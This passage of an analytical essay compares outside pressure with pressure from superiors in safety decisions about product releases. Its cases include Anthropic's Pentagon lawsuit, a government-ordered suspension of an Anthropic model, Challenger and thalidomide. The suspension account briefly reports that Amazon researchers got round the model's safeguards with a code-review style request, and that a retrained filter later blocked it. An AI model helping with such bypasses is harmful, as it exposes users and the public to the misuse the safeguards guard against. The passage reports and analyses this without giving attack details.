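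On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of wide significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

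### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government forced the company to suspend the model, along with the less restricted Mythos 5. The government acted after a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, 11 June, to share a report on how its researchers had got round the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Amazon's motive is unclear. Its spokesperson said only that governments often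 seek Amazon's advice on security risks.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the two models, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It believed that the technique consisted essentially of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. In later tests, eight other models, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one working attack that Fable had produced. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, also thought the government had overreacted,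 but Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report and had a strong interest in minimising the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that officials would not have acted if it had fixed the fault or paused access itself.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the suspension ended. The company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day.

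The suspension is therefore a case of outside pressure, but in the opposite direction from the other two. Merrell wanted an official to allow a product's release and Hegseth wanted a company to lift its conditions, while here the outsiders wanted a product withdrawn. The result is also hard to call a success for caution, because although the government got a stronger filter, the evidence that the old one was dangerous remains disputed.

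### Comparing the two kinds of pressure

Pressure from outside and pressure from above plausibly differ in six ways, though each difference has clear exceptions.

A superior directly controls careers. Stockton Rush fired OceanGate's marine director days after they disagreed about safety, whereas Merrell could only complain about Kelsey to someone else. An outsider can still endanger people's posts by controlling something their organisation needs. Three of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 lost their seats, although neither Microsoft nor the staff had authority over them. Microsoft could offer the staff jobs, and the staff could threaten to take them.

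It matters who holds the evidence, and that can be an outsider as well as a superior. Before the Challenger launch, managers did not pass the engineers' objections to the senior officials above them. In the thalidomide case, Merrell was the outsider and held the trial data, while Kelsey had to learn about nerve damage from a medical journal. The government likewise knew more than it told Anthropic about its reasons for acting against Fable 5.

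Demands between organisations are more likely to leave a record than informal remarks within one. Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and contract drafts for three months, and the public can read about them because Anthropic's lawsuit brought them into court. But the first demands to withdraw Fable 5 came by telephone, and pressure from above is sometimes recorded. Churchill put his wish to use gas in a written minute, and Rush recorded the meeting before he fired his director. A wise adviser can confirm an oral instruction by email, but this takes some nerve if the boss has deliberately avoided writing anything down.

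Outsiders often have to accept that the other side may refuse. The law expressly allowed Kelsey to find an application incomplete, and a supplier can normally turn down a contract, whereas an employee who refuses a lawful instruction may be insubordinate. But outside pressure can also be binding. Anthropic could challenge the order against Fable 5 but not simply decline it. Some people inside an organisation also have a recognised right to refuse. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both declined to approve a shuttle launch, though the head of the agency could still overrule them.

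A company under outside pressure can go to court and find allies more easily than an employee can. Anthropic's supporters in the Washington case included 149 former judges, retired military officers, technology trade associations, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians later backed its request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). OceanGate's director, by comparison, complained to a federal agency that never began an investigation, and he gave up after the company sued him.

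Courts are of little use when a decision is urgent. In the spring, the appeals court took four weeks to refuse Anthropic's emergency request, which was longer than the suspension of Fable 5 lasted. In June, the company complied while trying to persuade the government to change its position. Employees can also have powerful allies without going to court, as Altman did when nearly all the staff demanded his return.

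The last difference is who takes the blame. Rush told OceanGate's director of engineering that someone had to take responsibility for the failed hull and that it would not be Rush. Superiors sometimes accept the blame, as Michael Griffin did publicly for the 2006 shuttle launch after overruling his two officials. When outsiders force a decision, the leader can point to them, as Anthropic did when it told customers that a government order had cut off their access. A leader who refuses an outsider has no such protection. Trump accused Anthropic of putting American lives at risk, and if a military operation had later failed without Claude, the company would have been an obvious target for blame.

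These exceptions suggest that a person under pressure should first ask whether the other party can dismiss them, whether it controls the evidence, and whether anyone would protect them if they refused, and only then whether the pressure comes from inside or outside. By these measures, a salaried tester is usually more exposed to her chief executive than her company is to a customer. But a company may be almost as exposed as an employee when the pressure comes from a government that is also its regulator and a large customer.

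The cases of outside pressure are also a biased sample. People remember Kelsey because she resisted and turned out to be right. A reviewer who gave way to a drug company, or held up a good drug for a year, would rarely become famous.

### How outside pressure becomes pressure from above

The two kinds of pressure often affect the same decision. On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA, Thiokol's customer, objected to the company's advice to wait, and Robert Lund's boss at Thiokol then pressed him to change it.

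An AI company can go through the same steps. Suppose a rival launches a strong model, and investors ask the chief executive when hers will be ready. She can tell them to wait or give them a date. If she gives a date, her managers plan around it, and the safety team learns that it has two weeks for tests that need six. The investors might have accepted a later date if someone had explained why, but the testers cannot find this out because they do not talk to the investors.

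The leaked recording from Microsoft shows part of this process. Pressure from market competition reached John Montgomery's staff as the wishes of two named superiors.

The chief executive has a choice when she receives the demand. In the race model, a rival close behind gives her a reason to cut precautions but does not force her to. The clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival's release gives her a formal way to do so. If she has already promised investors a date, research on accountability would predict that she is also likely to look for arguments for keeping it.

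A leader who cites an outside demand may not be reporting it accurately. "The board wants this" and "we'll lose the customer" are convenient claims that subordinates can rarely check. A leader who already wants to launch may welcome outside pressure because it lets her present her own preference as a necessity. Staff could reasonably ask to see the customer's request, or ask what would happen if the company offered a later date.

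Trump's order of 27 February was outside pressure for Anthropic, which could resist it in court, but for civil servants it came from the top of their own chain of command. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes internal State Department instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, "[p]er POTUS", meaning on the president's orders. An official who thought Claude was useful and safe had far less room to object than Anthropic did.

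Leaders can also shield their staff from outside pressure. Smith did this for Kelsey, and Amodei did it when he refused Hegseth. If Amodei had agreed, any Anthropic engineer who doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons would have had to challenge a signed contract that the chief executive had approved. Common Dreams reports that several employees publicly praised his refusal. Their support probably made refusing easier for him, but it is little evidence of what they would have done if he had agreed.

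Amodei had strong reasons to agree to the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic told the court that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. That estimate may be high, but a smaller company might not survive losing a fraction of that amount. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the September ruling stands, executives at other companies will have a new reason to overrule employees who want limits on military use.

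### How outside rules can help an insider

An outside rule can protect an employee who objects to a release by giving her a stronger argument. Instead of telling her chief executive that she would prefer to wait, a tester can say that the company would break the law by going ahead. This objection is easier to raise and harder to dismiss as nervousness. It also gives the executive a reason for the delay that he or she can offer impatient investors.

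Kelsey had this kind of help, though the rule she worked under was weak. A drug was approved automatically unless she objected in time, so she had to find a new reason for each delay. In 1962, after the thalidomide story became public, Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. FDA reviewers could then take more time without the drug going on sale by default. The agency's published safety standard for the Covid-19 vaccine later served a similar purpose, because officials could not weaken it unnoticed.

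To help someone inside an AI company, a rule has to specify what must happen before release and who may stop the release if it doesn't happen. For example, a rule could require the company to finish a named test and send the results to a regulator. If it required only "appropriate" testing, the tester and the chief executive would be left arguing over the word. After the Fable suspension, Anthropic publicly promised to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Its staff could use this to press for more time, since skipping the government's tests would now break that promise.

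Outside approval can also weaken an objector's position. Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to launch Fable 5, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials did not object. An employee with doubts might have heard that the government had no problem with the model. But officials who receive such a notice may not have tested the model or formed a view of it, and people inside the company can easily mistake their silence for approval.

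Unwritten government power is especially unreliable as a check on releases. An administration official told Axios that any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. That may encourage companies to consult officials early, but testers still wouldn't know which result should delay a launch, and a chief executive with good connections might get an exception. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Predictable rules would serve the company's interests, but they would also help any employee who needs to cite them.

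### The case for correction from inside

One can argue, however, that insiders know more and can correct a leader with less disruption. Testers see a fault before the product goes on sale, know which part of the system caused it, and can suggest a two-week delay or a narrower release. Outsiders usually get involved later and have less precise tools. The government could not adjust Fable's filter, so it used export controls, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model over a technique that may have added little danger.

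Both sides' accounts of that episode support this view. Anthropic says it could fix the fault with a better filter, and the source close to the government says officials would have left the company alone if it had fixed the fault or paused access on its own. On either account, an early correction from inside the company would have been much less disruptive than the order.

Insiders can also change a leader's mind without making him defend himself in public. Churchill's planners persuaded him to drop the gas plan in just over three weeks, though he did so grudgingly. Hegseth and Amodei argued partly through the press, and each complained about the other side's publicity. After that, whichever of them offered a compromise would have looked defeated. Private corrections rarely become public, so accounts based on lawsuits and inquiries must underestimate how often they happen.

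However, insiders can correct a decision easily only if the leader is willing to listen. Roger Boisjoly knew more about cold O-rings than anyone at NASA, but his managers overruled him in half an hour. Insiders may also share a leader's blind spots. Anthropic arranged for its own staff, two governments and private testers to spend thousands of hours in total looking for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a way around them within days of the launch. Anthropic called the weakness minor and may have been right, but a company that has just launched a product is poorly placed to judge how serious its flaws are.

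The people who know most about a danger sometimes work for the organisation that wants to release the product. Merrell's staff could have investigated the reports of nerve damage long before Kelsey read about them, at little expense to anyone but the company. Kelsey had less information and had to rely on a filing cabinet of Merrell's papers, but she could keep the drug off the market without asking Merrell's president.
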